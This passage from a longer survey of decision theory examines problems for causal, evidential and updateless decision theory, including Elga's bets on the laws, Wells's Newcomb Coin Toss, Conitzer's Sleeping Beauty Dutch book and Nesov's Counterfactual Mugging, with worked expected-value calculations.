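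Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of what would happen under each option can give causal decision theorists everything they want. The proof compares two problems in which you either raise your hand or keep it down. In both, D is the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, and you think D is more likely true than false.

In "Betting on the laws", you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You want only to be right. It seems you should raise your hand.

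In "Newcomb on the past", you get a large prize if H is true and a small prize if you keep your hand down. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, given D, leads to your raising your hand now. The large prize corresponds to the million in Newcomb's problem, and the small prize to the extra $1,000. Keeping your hand down pays more whether or not H is true, so two-boxers should keep it down.

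Elga's result covers every theory that values an act by its expected payoff on the supposition that you perform it, whatever "supposition" means. This includes EDT and the standard versions of CDT. Let P(up) be your credences on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P(down) your credences on the supposition that you don't. We can put the proof in four steps:

1. Endorsing D must look better than denying it, so P(up) of D is greater than P(down) of not-D.
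2. Keeping your hand down must look better however large the prize for H is, so P(up) of H can't be greater than P(down) of H.
3. If you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true. So P(up) of D is at most P(up) of H.
4. If you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false. So P(down) of H is at most P(down) of not-D.

By steps 3, 2 and 4, P(up) of D is at most P(down) of not-D, which contradicts step 1.

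To see where the conflict comes from, suppose you are 90 per cent confident in D whichever act you suppose. If you suppose that you raise your hand, you must be at least 90 per cent confident in H, and if you suppose that you don't, you can be at most 10 per cent confident in it. So your credence about the state of the world in 1900 has to change with the act you suppose, even though you can't affect that state. If you keep that credence fixed instead, your credence in the laws has to change.

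Under CDT, you hold fixed whatever you can't influence, which includes the past and the laws of nature. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, the requirement to hold the past fixed and the requirement to hold the laws fixed are each natural by themselves. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws together leave only one act possible, so you can't consistently hold both fixed while you consider the alternatives.

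Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman would hold the laws fixed and let the past vary. On their view, if you had acted differently, the world would always have been very slightly different. An agent who follows CDT then endorses well-supported laws and takes Bet 2. But Williamson and Sandgren object that the difficulty returns for bets on history. If the scientist is convinced of determinism and her paper is about whether the universe was once in a certain state, CDT permits her to deny that it was, however strong her evidence.

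Elga thinks one could reasonably give up the verdict about the laws, the verdict about two-boxing, or the idea of valuing acts by supposition. But Elga finds all three attractive and, as a causal decision theorist, would rather not have to choose among them.

### The laws as a predictor

Fusco (2023) defends CDT in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* by treating the laws as a predictor. Someone who knew the true laws and the state of the world in 1900 could use them to forecast whether you will raise your hand. If D is true, H amounts to the claim that she would forecast that you will. In Ahmed's bet, P likewise amounts to the claim that she would forecast that you will take Bet 2. Bets on the laws are therefore closely related to bets against a predictor, except that nobody has to make the forecast.

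Elga's proof assumes that you have the same credences in both problems. Fusco replies that this need only be true when you start deliberating, since a causal decision theorist's credences about a forecast can change as she deliberates, as they do in Death in Damascus. The two problems offer different prizes, so you may lean towards different acts and end up with different credences about what the laws predict.

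Fusco illustrates this with two problems in which you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay at home or take a free bus to Secaucus. In one, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go. You start out 75 per cent confident that she forecast staying. The expected value of staying is then $7.50 and that of going is $3.75, so you lean towards staying, which makes you more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

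In the other problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she forecast that you would stay, and $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus regardless. This is a small Newcomb's problem. Going is $5 better whatever you believe about the forecast, so you go. You can therefore consistently start with the same credences in both cases, yet stay in one and go in the other.

Fusco points out that if you faced both of Elga's problems at once, you would have to add up the prizes, and keeping your hand down would no longer pay more in every state unless the small Newcomb prize was larger than the prize for being right about D. If it wasn't larger, two-boxers would have no special reason to keep their hand down.

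A drawback of Fusco's version of CDT is that it allows any ratifiable act. In the Hoboken case, staying and going are both ratifiable, so it permits you to settle for $10 when you could have become equally confident of getting $15.

Fusco's defence weakens Elga's proof, but it doesn't remove the sure loss in Ahmed's original bet. Bet 1 is $9 better at every credence in P, so deliberation will never lead you to Bet 2 as long as P counts as independent of your choice.

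### Ignoring outcomes that the laws rule out

Sandgren and Williamson (2020) address the sure loss in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. In one of their cases, Simone is offered a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if a proposition about the past is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She is 99 per cent confident of the proposition, so CDT's usual calculation values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90. But she also knows that if the proposition is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. She can't win the car without a miracle, so she should decline.

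Under their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, you set aside any combination of an act and a state that you know would break the laws. You then rescale your credences in the remaining states to add up to 1 and apply CDT as usual. For Simone, only the $10 loss remains. In Ahmed's bet, Bet 1 is worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so you take Bet 2.

In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, you don't know that any outcome would break the laws, so you still take both boxes. But the theory doesn't always recommend two-boxing. If you were certain of D in Newcomb on the past, you would have to ignore the possibility of keeping your hand down and still getting the large prize, so you should raise your hand. Sandgren and Williamson had hoped the theory would recommend two-boxing in every case, but Solomon's *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* raises several worries about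 whether it can.

Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure you have to be that an outcome would break the laws before you ignore it. If you have to be certain, someone who is 99 per cent sure should still take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, there must be some threshold, and it is hard to see why a tiny change in confidence should reverse the advice.

Kment raises a more serious objection in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 60 per cent chance of landing tails. P is the proposition that the past and the laws determine that you don't raise your arm. You win $1 by raising your arm if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by not raising it if P is true and the coin landed tails. If you raise it, P is false and you need heads, so your chance of winning is 40 per cent. If you don't, P is true and you need tails, so your chance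 is 60 per cent. Kment argues that Selective CDT nevertheless recommends raising your arm, because the laws allow you to win or lose whichever you do.

Selective CDT doesn't help with bets on the laws either, so Williamson and Sandgren propose two further repairs. One is to consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are the same as ours but the scientist does something they rule out. She would then be right to endorse L exactly when L is true, and her credence in L can guide her. This requires a theory of which impossible worlds are most like ours, since in some of them every contradiction is true.

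The other repair is to read her as betting on the laws of *our* world, which would still be the laws of our world if she had acted differently. A critic could insist that the bet is about whatever laws would hold if she made it. Williamson and Sandgren answer that this isn't a genuine decision, because the states would then depend on her acts. That answer is less convincing than the repair, since it is easy to imagine somebody offering such a bet.

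James Joyce makes a similar claim about Ahmed's bet on the past. He argues that if the past and the laws determine what you do, you couldn't have done better, so you should decide as if they don't. Kment tests this with a case in which you are nearly certain that determinism is true and must choose between betting on it and betting against it. Betting on it wins $1 million if it is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it loses $1 million if it is true and wins $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, you should ignore the possibility that determinism is true and bet against it to win the dollar, which is hard to accept.

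### When to switch from CDT to EDT

Kment's own theory starts from the idea that when you evaluate an act, you should hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature. If those facts rule an act out, you can't evaluate it, so you should evaluate each act on the assumption that they leave it possible.

For the cases discussed here, this leads to a mixture of EDT and CDT:

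Value of an act = w × (its value under EDT, if the unaffected facts determine your choice) + (1 − w) × (its value under CDT, if they don't)

The weight w is your credence that the unaffected facts determine your choice, given that they leave the act possible. In Ahmed's bet, you are certain that these facts determine your choice, so w is 1 and you take Bet 2. The theory also gives the right answer in the coin case.

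The main objection is what it implies for Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent accurate and your credence that the million is in the box is ½. If you are certain that the unaffected facts don't determine your choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If you are certain that they do, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The switch is abrupt. On this view, you should two-box if you are certain that the past and the laws give one of the acts a 99.99 per cent chance, but one-box if you are certain that they give it a 100 per cent chance.

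Kment answers that we should expect this jump if we are to judge each act on the assumption that it is possible. But if you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, one-boxing is better once your credence that the unaffected facts determine your choice is above about 0.2 per cent. At these stakes, almost everyone who isn't sure that determinism is false would have to one-box, so a causal decision theorist who accepts Kment's theory gives up most of what CDT was meant to deliver.

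The theory can also tell you to deny laws that you think are probably true. In another of Kment's cases, you have these credences:

| Possibility | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and determines that you deny it | 60% |
| L is true and determines that you assert it | 10% |
| L is false and your choice is a matter of chance | 30% |

You are 70 per cent confident in L. But to evaluate asserting it, you set aside the 60 per cent, which leaves a one-in-four chance of being right. To evaluate denying it, you set aside the 10 per cent, which leaves a one-in-three chance. On this theory, you should therefore deny L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but most people will probably see it as a reason to doubt the theory.

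### Causes without an order in time

All these replies accept that your choice has no causal influence on P, but one could deny this. According to Peter Menzies and Huw Price's agency theory of causation, a cause is essentially something an agent can use to bring about its effect. If P is correlated with your choice even when you choose freely, your choice counts as a cause of P. CDT would then give P a probability of 0 if you take Bet 1 and 1 if you take Bet 2, and so recommend Bet 2.

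Ahmed replies that if determinism is true, this would make every human action a cause of the past events that determined it. He doubts that a theory with this consequence is still about causation, but admits he has no further argument against someone who accepts it.

*Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* takes a related approach, using graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects. The usual, temporal reading of CDT treats the arrows as physical processes ordered in time, while the structural reading treats them as constraints on where the variation in a system comes from. For the structural reading, the paper proposes an axiom for deciding which way the arrows point in a decision problem.

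The paper supports this with a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. An adversary can trick an agent who follows temporal CDT into making worse choices than necessary. An agent who follows structural CDT isn't tricked, and also does better in a series of standard decision problems.

The bandit problem is a useful addition to Ahmed's bet because the agent loses by making a kind of choice that computer scientists routinely study. But better results don't by themselves show that the arrows in a causal model point the right way. To recommend Bet 2, structural CDT would have to make P depend on your choice, and it would then face Ahmed's objection about influencing the distant past. Its defenders would also have to explain whether the forecast in Newcomb's problem depends on your choice in the same way. If the forecast does, structural CDT recommends one-boxing,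 which most causal decision theorists reject.

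## Bets on which evidential decision theory loses

Causal decision theorists have taken most of the losses so far, and one-boxers ask them why they aren't rich if they are so smart. As Wells recounts in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, David Lewis looked for a case in which evidential decision theorists would do worse instead, and in 1981 he regretfully concluded there was none. Philosophers have since proposed several.

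### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, imagines that Mary is betting on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90 per cent of these games. For each game, Mary must take one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

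If this is all she knows, betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70, so every theory recommends betting on the Yankees.

Just before each bet, a predictor who is never wrong about Mary's bets or the results of games tells her whether she will win. If she hears that she will win, a bet on the Yankees will pay $1 and a bet on the Red Sox will pay $2. If she hears that she will lose, the Yankees bet will cost her $2 and the Red Sox bet only $1. Under EDT, the Red Sox bet is therefore worth $1 more after either announcement, so Mary always takes it. The Red Sox still lose nine games out of ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents per game.

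CDT weights the payoffs by her credence that each team will win. The announcement doesn't mention the teams, so if her credence in the Yankees stays at 90 per cent, she bets on them and gains 70 cents per game. Under UDT, always backing the Yankees is also a better policy than always backing the Red Sox.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. We can see the problem by separating the games according to what the bettor hears:

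| | Hears "you will win" | Hears "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | $1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | $0.70 |
| Always backs the Red Sox | $2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

People who back the Red Sox always do better than others who hear the same announcement, but they do worse overall because they hear bad news nine times as often. Wells explains that the objection depends on when we ask Mary what she expects. Before the announcement, she expects the Red Sox bet to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend it. Once she hears the announcement, EDT recommends the bet and she expects it to do better.

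Schwarz thinks, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, that this defence assumes EDT. It judges a theory by what its followers can expect given their evidence when they choose, which is EDT's own standard. But anyone who watches a whole season can see that Mary is losing money, and one-boxers appeal to the same kind of record when they say that two-boxers end up poor.

Ahmed and Price also argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when it makes sense to believe in backward causation. The set-up does look odd. Suppose Mary backed the Yankees whenever she was told she would win and the Red Sox whenever she was told she would lose. If the Red Sox were going to win the next game, the predictor could not truthfully tell her either that she would win or that she would lose.

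The case also gives little support to CDT. Arntzenius assumes that the causal bettor has no credences about which bet he will make. Suppose instead that he knows he will back the Yankees, and then hears that he will lose. He can infer that the Red Sox will win, so by CDT he should now back the Red Sox. But if he becomes sure that he will do that, he can infer that the Yankees will win. He is in the same position as the man in the Death in Damascus case. Wells shows that if both bettors understood themselves and could pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series, both would pay it, and the causal bettor would end up no better off than the evidential one.

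### Paying not to see a light

Wells designed a case without this instability, called Newcomb Coin Toss. A box contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. You get the box whether you take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free is worth ½ × $6,000 − ½ × $4,000 = $1,000, and buying it is worth −$2,000, so buying seems pointless.

Once the contents are settled, a predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box and sets a light accordingly:

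| | Forecast: you take it for free | Forecast: you buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Box contains the cheque | Light on | On or off, by coin toss |
| Box contains the bill | On or off, by coin toss | Light off |

You then either look at the light, which costs nothing, or pay $2,000 to go ahead without looking. After that, you either buy the box or take it for free.

Suppose the predictor is infallible, and an evidential decision theorist looks and sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor foresaw this, and the light would have been off if the box had contained the bill. She would therefore be certain to have the cheque. If she takes the box for free, the light would have been on whenever the box contained the cheque and half the time when it contained the bill, so her chance of having the cheque is only 2/3. If she sees that the light is off, her chance of having the cheque is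 1/3 if she buys the box and zero if she takes it for free. Under EDT, her options have these values:

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Whatever she sees, buying looks $333 better. It still looks about $200 better if the predictor is only 99 per cent accurate.

Before looking, she knows that this will happen. At that stage, buying the box is no evidence about its contents, because the coin was fair and the predictor had no influence on it. She therefore compares:

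Look at the light, then buy the box: −$2,000

Pay the fee, then take the box for free: $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000

The evidential decision theorist therefore pays $2,000 to stop herself from wasting $3,000, and she loses $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist looks at the light and takes the box for free, because that leaves her $3,000 better off whatever the box contains, and she gains $1,000 on average. UDT recommends the same choice, since no policy changes what is in the box and buying it only costs money.

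Two-boxers say that one-boxers are richer because the predictor gives them better boxes. Evidential decision theorists can't explain their losses this way in Wells's case, because a fair coin flip determines what is in everybody's box before the predictor arrives. Wells therefore thinks their losses show that their decisions are irrational.

Arntzenius offers a diagnosis of both cases. If a friend shares your goals and initial beliefs but has learned something she isn't allowed to tell you, you should take her advice about what to do. Your future self, after seeing the light, is such a friend, so it is strange to pay $2,000 to keep her uninformed. Arntzenius traces the problem to the probabilities that EDT uses. If you expect to learn something, the average of the credences you might end up with should equal your present credence. This doesn't generally hold for credences conditional on your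 acts, so an evidential decision theorist can know in advance that any news will change her mind in the same direction. But CDT can also give advice that its followers expect to reject later, as it did for the buyer who paid on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes.

One reply to Wells is that the evidential decision theorist loses only because she can't bind herself. EDT would recommend committing at the start to look at the light and then take the box for free. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that a theory isn't at fault if it leads people to disaster only when they can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting that claim. Wells does too, and points out that the causal decision theorist can't bind herself either but still ends up richer.

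Wells finds a weaker principle more plausible, on which a bad result doesn't count against any one theory if every theory needs binding to avoid it. This doesn't help EDT here, because CDT avoids the loss without binding. By the same standard, the 20-cent fee that CDT pays in the Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out counts against CDT, because EDT avoids the fee without binding.

Isaacs and Levinstein, themselves critics of EDT, raise another objection to the comparison, which they credit to Ahmed. The two bettors have different credences about what they will do later, so they don't face the same decision problem. This is a fair point about the fee, since a causal decision theorist who expected to buy the box after seeing the light would pay the fee too. But their expectations differ only because EDT recommends paying $3,000 for a free box and CDT doesn't. It would be odd to excuse a theory's bad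 advice because its followers can predict it.

### An envelope from Alpha

The evidential decision theorist in Wells's case pays to avoid a worse loss, but in *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha*, she turns down free money. This is the case where Omega offers you £10 and truthfully says it predicted that you would refuse if and only if Alpha's envelope contains £1 million. You keep the envelope whatever happens. If Alpha tossed a fair coin to decide whether to fill it, and Omega appears whenever its announcement would be true, there are four possibilities:

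| | Envelope full | Envelope empty |
|---|---|---|
| You would take the £10 | Omega stays away, you get £1,000,000 | Omega visits, you get £10 |
| You would refuse the £10 | Omega visits, you get £1,000,000 | Omega stays away, you get £0 |

Before the coin toss, taking the £10 is worth £500,005 on average and refusing it is worth £500,000, so UDT recommends taking it, as does CDT. EDT recommends refusing, because people who meet Omega and refuse find the million. Before Omega appears, however, EDT also recommends taking the £10, and paying up to £5 to commit yourself to doing so.

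Several people in the discussion wanted to refuse, including some who would one-box in Newcomb's problem, and one called taking the money "a higher-order version of the two-box mistake". But Omega visits refusers only if they have already won. Another participant compared refusing to selling lottery winners the same dietary supplement you take yourself. Those sales would make people who take the supplement more likely to be lottery winners, but they wouldn't help you win.

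That seems right, and it persuaded some people who had wanted to refuse. Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, Alpha doesn't consider what you are disposed to do.

A more cautious reason to refuse is that you may have misunderstood the puzzle, and refusing would actually win you the million. Even a 1 in 100,000 chance of this would justify giving up £10. One participant was about 95 per cent sure of understanding the puzzle and would still have refused the £10, but was happy to take £100,000. Refusing for this reason is sensible under any theory, but it isn't a defence of EDT's advice to people who do understand the puzzle.

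Refusing costs only £5 on average, but a small change to the story makes EDT's advice much more expensive. Suppose Omega asks you for £900,000 and says that the million is in the envelope if and only if it predicted you would pay. Payers then meet Omega when their envelope is full, and refusers meet Omega when theirs is empty. Once Omega appears, EDT values paying at £100,000 and refusing at nothing, so it recommends paying. But payers are no more likely than refusers to receive a full envelope, and they hand over £900,000 half the time, so the policy costs them £450,000 on average. CDT and UDT recommend refusing.

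### Sleeping Beauty's bets

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* relies on a drug that causes forgetting instead of a predictor like Omega, whose possibility is easy to doubt. In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, an experimenter puts Beauty to sleep on Sunday and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If it lands tails, he wakes her on Monday, makes her forget it, and wakes her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. "Halfers" think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3.

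Conitzer avoids this dispute by having the experimenter wake Beauty on both days and toss two coins to choose her rooms. The first coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and the second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. There are four equally likely sequences: white then grey, white then black, black then white, and black then grey.

If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out the sequence black then grey. Each of the other three sequences includes one white room, so halfers and thirders should agree that each has a probability of 1/3. In two of them, she wakes in a black room on the other day.

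A bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet. On Sunday, she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a ticket that pays $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. If she accepts every bet, her gains and losses are:

| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
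| Sunday's bet | $22 | −$20 |
| Bets on waking | −$24 (one bet) | $18 (two bets at $9 each) |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth ½ × $22 − ½ × $20 = $1, so both EDT and CDT recommend it. When she wakes in a white room, there is a 2/3 chance that Tuesday's room is the opposite colour. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she accepts here, she almost certainly accepts in the black room too, so she counts both wins:

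EDT: 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

CDT: 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2

The evidential decision theorist accepts, and does the same if she wakes in the black room, so she is certain to lose $2. A causal decision theorist takes only Sunday's bet. UDT also recommends taking only Sunday's bet, because accepting the later bets is worth ½ × $18 − ½ × $24 = −$3 ex ante.

The evidential decision theorist goes wrong because she considers a biased sample of her bets. In the white room, she includes the black-room bet in her calculation whenever it wins. She leaves it out in the only sequence where it loses, black then grey, because being in the white room rules that sequence out.

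The result requires Beauty's choice in one room to be good evidence about her choice in the other. If accepting in the white room raises the probability that she accepts in the black room by d, then under EDT, accepting is worth 6d − 2 dollars more than refusing, so she accepts only if d is above 1/3. If a brain scan showed that she used separate parts of her brain to decide in white and black rooms, EDT would recommend refusing. But the argument only has to work in one version of the story, so Conitzer can stipulate a scan showing that the colour of the room makes no difference to how she decides.

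The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. He could sleep and forget alongside her, so she learns nothing from his offers. Her loss is therefore more embarrassing than losing to a bookmaker who has seen the result.

People who follow EDT can lose money even without memory loss. Conitzer describes two people who think alike and share a bank account, one of whom wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black rooms. If they follow EDT and can't communicate, they lose $2 between them. He admits that this is less clearly irrational, because rational people can make each other worse off in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though these two, unlike the prisoners, want the same thing.

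Earlier work had suggested that EDT protects halfers from Dutch books. In the original problem, Christopher Hitchcock offers Beauty a bet each time she wakes that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. This seems fair to a halfer, but one who follows EDT realises that she would lose twice on tails, so she values the bet at ½ × $10 − ½ × $20 = −$5 and refuses. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, uses this to argue that halfers who follow EDT have the best answer to the problem. But Rachael Briggs's proof that these halfers are safe from Dutch books assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. That isn't true in the coloured rooms, and Zhang doesn't address Conitzer's bets.

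Forgetting can also hurt causal decision theorists. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) describes a game with no coin toss, in which Beauty wakes three times and presses "left" or "right" each time. She gets $200 if she never presses "right", $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She is sure that her choices on the other two days match each other. Whether she presses "left" or "right" on those days, pressing "right" today adds $100, so under CDT she presses it every time and gets $100. Under EDT, she presses "left" every time and gets $200.

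Conitzer proves that this can't happen to a thirder who follows CDT if the payoffs from her separate choices add up. She then always maximises her ex ante winnings. The payoffs from the bets in the coloured rooms add up, so CDT has an advantage there that it lacks in the three-day game.

### Managing the news

Lewis thought EDT goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it recommends seeking good news instead of good outcomes, and he said it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree with him about EDT but not about Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory also recommends one-boxing, but on the grounds that your decision procedure influences the forecast, so a one-boxer can be seeking a better outcome and not just better news.

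They offer a case in which they think the charge is clearly true. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, they will release John unharmed, and if it landed tails, they will torture him. First they put him through two rounds, and in each round he sees a light that is either red or green. The chance of red is 90 per cent if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He then forgets the round. He knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he has just seen a red light.

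Paying can't affect the coin, and John will gain nothing by seeing more red lights. But under EDT he should pay. To see why, we can count the red lights he would see on average, depending on how the coin landed:

| | Tails | Heads | Chance of tails, given a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| John doesn't pay | 1.80 | 0.20 | 1.80 / 2.00 = 90% |
| John pays | 1.89 | 0.29 | 1.89 / 2.18 = 86.7% |

If he is the sort of person who pays, he sees an extra 0.09 red lights on average whichever way the coin landed. This makes each red light slightly weaker evidence of tails, so paying lowers his credence that he will be tortured by about 3.3 percentage points. He pays $2 at most, so EDT recommends paying if avoiding torture is worth more than about $61 to him.

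Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before you get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends you false warnings. The false warnings would make each warning less worrying, but you would have just as many migraines. An EDT agent wouldn't pay for future false warnings. But if you had just received a warning, it would be good news to learn that you had already paid for false ones. Similarly, John pays now to get evidence that he paid before.

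In Wells's case, the evidential decision theorist pays a fee to prevent a bad purchase later, which is at least a real benefit, but none of John's later choices depends on whether he pays. People who pay are tortured as often as people who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer, so CDT, UDT and functional decision theory all recommend keeping the money.

Defenders of EDT could question the probabilities. Some philosophers hold that seeing red *now* tells John nothing about the coin beyond the fact that he sees red at least once. On that view, his credence in tails is 0.495 / 0.59, or about 84 per cent, whether or not he pays, so EDT tells him to keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein answer this objection by adding a second coin, which decides whether the first or the second light is the bright one. John then never has the same experience twice, so all the main views about such cases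 yield the figures of 90 and 86.7 per cent.

Another defence is that John can learn what his choice would tell him before he makes it. Ellery Eells argued that people in Newcomb's problem can feel their inclinations, and that once they take these into account, the choice gives them no further evidence about the forecast. If so, EDT would recommend two-boxing. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that this can't work for John, because what matters is what he actually does. That is correct if he is certain to choose the same way in both rounds, whatever he feels. They add that the case also works without certainty, but the defence is stronger in that version. If John's choices match only because the same inclinations produce them, noticing his inclination to pay might give him all the good news without costing him a dollar.

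One could also require choices to be ratifiable, which would plausibly change EDT's advice. Isaacs and Levinstein object that such requirements sometimes rule out every option, as happened with CDT in the Adversarial Offer.

Ahmed denies that EDT deserves the label "ostrich". He argues that an ostrich-like theory would recommend manipulating your beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend this, because taking the pill is no evidence that everything is fantastic. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the point but think John's payment is foolish whatever we call it. Refusing Omega's £10 looks foolish for the same reason, though John's case has the advantage of not needing a predictor.

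This problem is serious for EDT but less serious for one-boxing, because someone who wants to one-box without paying John's kidnappers or refusing Omega's £10 can follow UDT.

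## Paying on a coin toss already lost

Under UDT, you follow the policy that looked best before anyone had observed anything. This leads to sensible choices in the cases of John's kidnappers and Omega's £10, but it sometimes means handing over money that you know will bring you nothing.

### Omega's request

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines that Omega, whom you know to be honest, tells you it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails. You had not heard of this arrangement before, and you will never meet Omega again.

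Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it landed tails in nearly all of them. You therefore can't take comfort in thinking that another version of you is collecting the $10,000.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value once you know it was tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| You would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

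Updateless decision theory (UDT) evaluates a policy by its expected value before the toss. The policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so UDT recommends paying even after you have lost.

CDT and EDT use your present credences, and you are now certain of tails. Under CDT, paying has no effect except to cost you $100. Under EDT, paying can't be evidence that the coin landed heads, because you already know that it landed tails. Paying is therefore worth −$100 under both theories, and both recommend refusing.

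The argument for paying doesn't require a perfect predictor. If Omega has probability r of correctly forecasting what you would do, the policy of paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and the policy of refusing is worth 5,000 × (1 − r) dollars. Paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

This would have been an excellent bet before the toss, but nobody is offering it to you now. The $4,950 figure is calculated with a probability of ½ for heads, and you know that the probability is now 0. If you could see how an ordinary coin had landed before betting, UDT would recommend betting on heads only when you saw heads. Here you can't collect after heads and refuse after tails, because Omega gives the $10,000 only to people who would pay after tails.

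People disposed to take only one box in Newcomb's problem usually get the million, even when the boxes are transparent. But someone who pays Omega after the coin lands tails knows when she pays that she will end up $100 poorer.

A commenter on Nesov's post offers a more familiar version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Most people would probably pay him, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But other commenters point out that you have a friendship to protect and would like Bob to do the same again. It is also natural to think that you owe Bob because he spent his own money on your behalf, whereas Omega hasn't spent anything on you.

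### A commitment you didn't make

If you had known about the game in advance, you should have committed to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega's request. CDT and EDT would both recommend signing it before the toss, as long as Omega's forecast would take it into account. The obvious objection to paying is that you made no such commitment before the toss, and after tails, making one can only cost you money.

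One reply is that you should want to be the sort of person who pays. Omega could just as easily have told you that the coin landed heads and that you missed out on $10,000 because you would have refused to pay after tails. You would then have wished you were a payer, and being a payer means paying when asked. Another commenter answers that heads was no longer possible once the coin had landed tails. That seems right. The first reply shows which disposition was best before the toss, but not why you should act on it when it can no longer help you.

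The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests making a general commitment today to do whatever you would have wanted to commit to, including in situations you haven't thought of. You would then pay Omega out of loyalty to your past self, just as you might get up early because you told yourself to the night before. This makes UDT's advice easier to accept, because nobody has to claim that paying is rational at the time. But someone who had never considered the matter before Omega turned up has made no such commitment. She can commit to paying in future games, and CDT and EDT may well encourage her to, but that gives her no reason to pay in this one.

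In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), DiGiovanni says he thinks you should commit to paying if you get the chance, but that someone "born into" the problem should keep her money, because the world in which the coin landed heads doesn't exist. He admits that he can't refute someone who takes it as a basic principle that decisions should be optimal ex ante.

Meacham defends a rule much like UDT, under which you do what you would have bound yourself to do, judging by your initial credences. When asked why initial credences should matter more than present ones, he replies that the question is hard to state without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximising expected value by your present credences, his rule will naturally look unreasonable. He also points out that the rule doesn't ignore what you have learned, since a plan can prescribe different acts for different situations.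 He thinks we should judge the rule by how intuitive its advice is. This defence works well for some of his examples but helps less here, because paying Omega strikes many people as absurd.

A better argument for paying is based on consistency. If you plan to try another shop when the first one is closed, finding it closed is no reason to change the plan. Before the toss, you would have planned to pay Omega if the coin landed tails. It then lands tails, as you planned for, and you still want the same things. But if you follow CDT or EDT, you abandon the plan.

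The buyer who paid on Monday to avoid Tuesday's boxes was inconsistent in a similar way, but she had learned nothing relevant in between. With the coin toss, the plan's only purpose was to earn $10,000 after heads, and you have learned that this won't happen. Dropping a plan is easier to excuse when it can no longer achieve its purpose.

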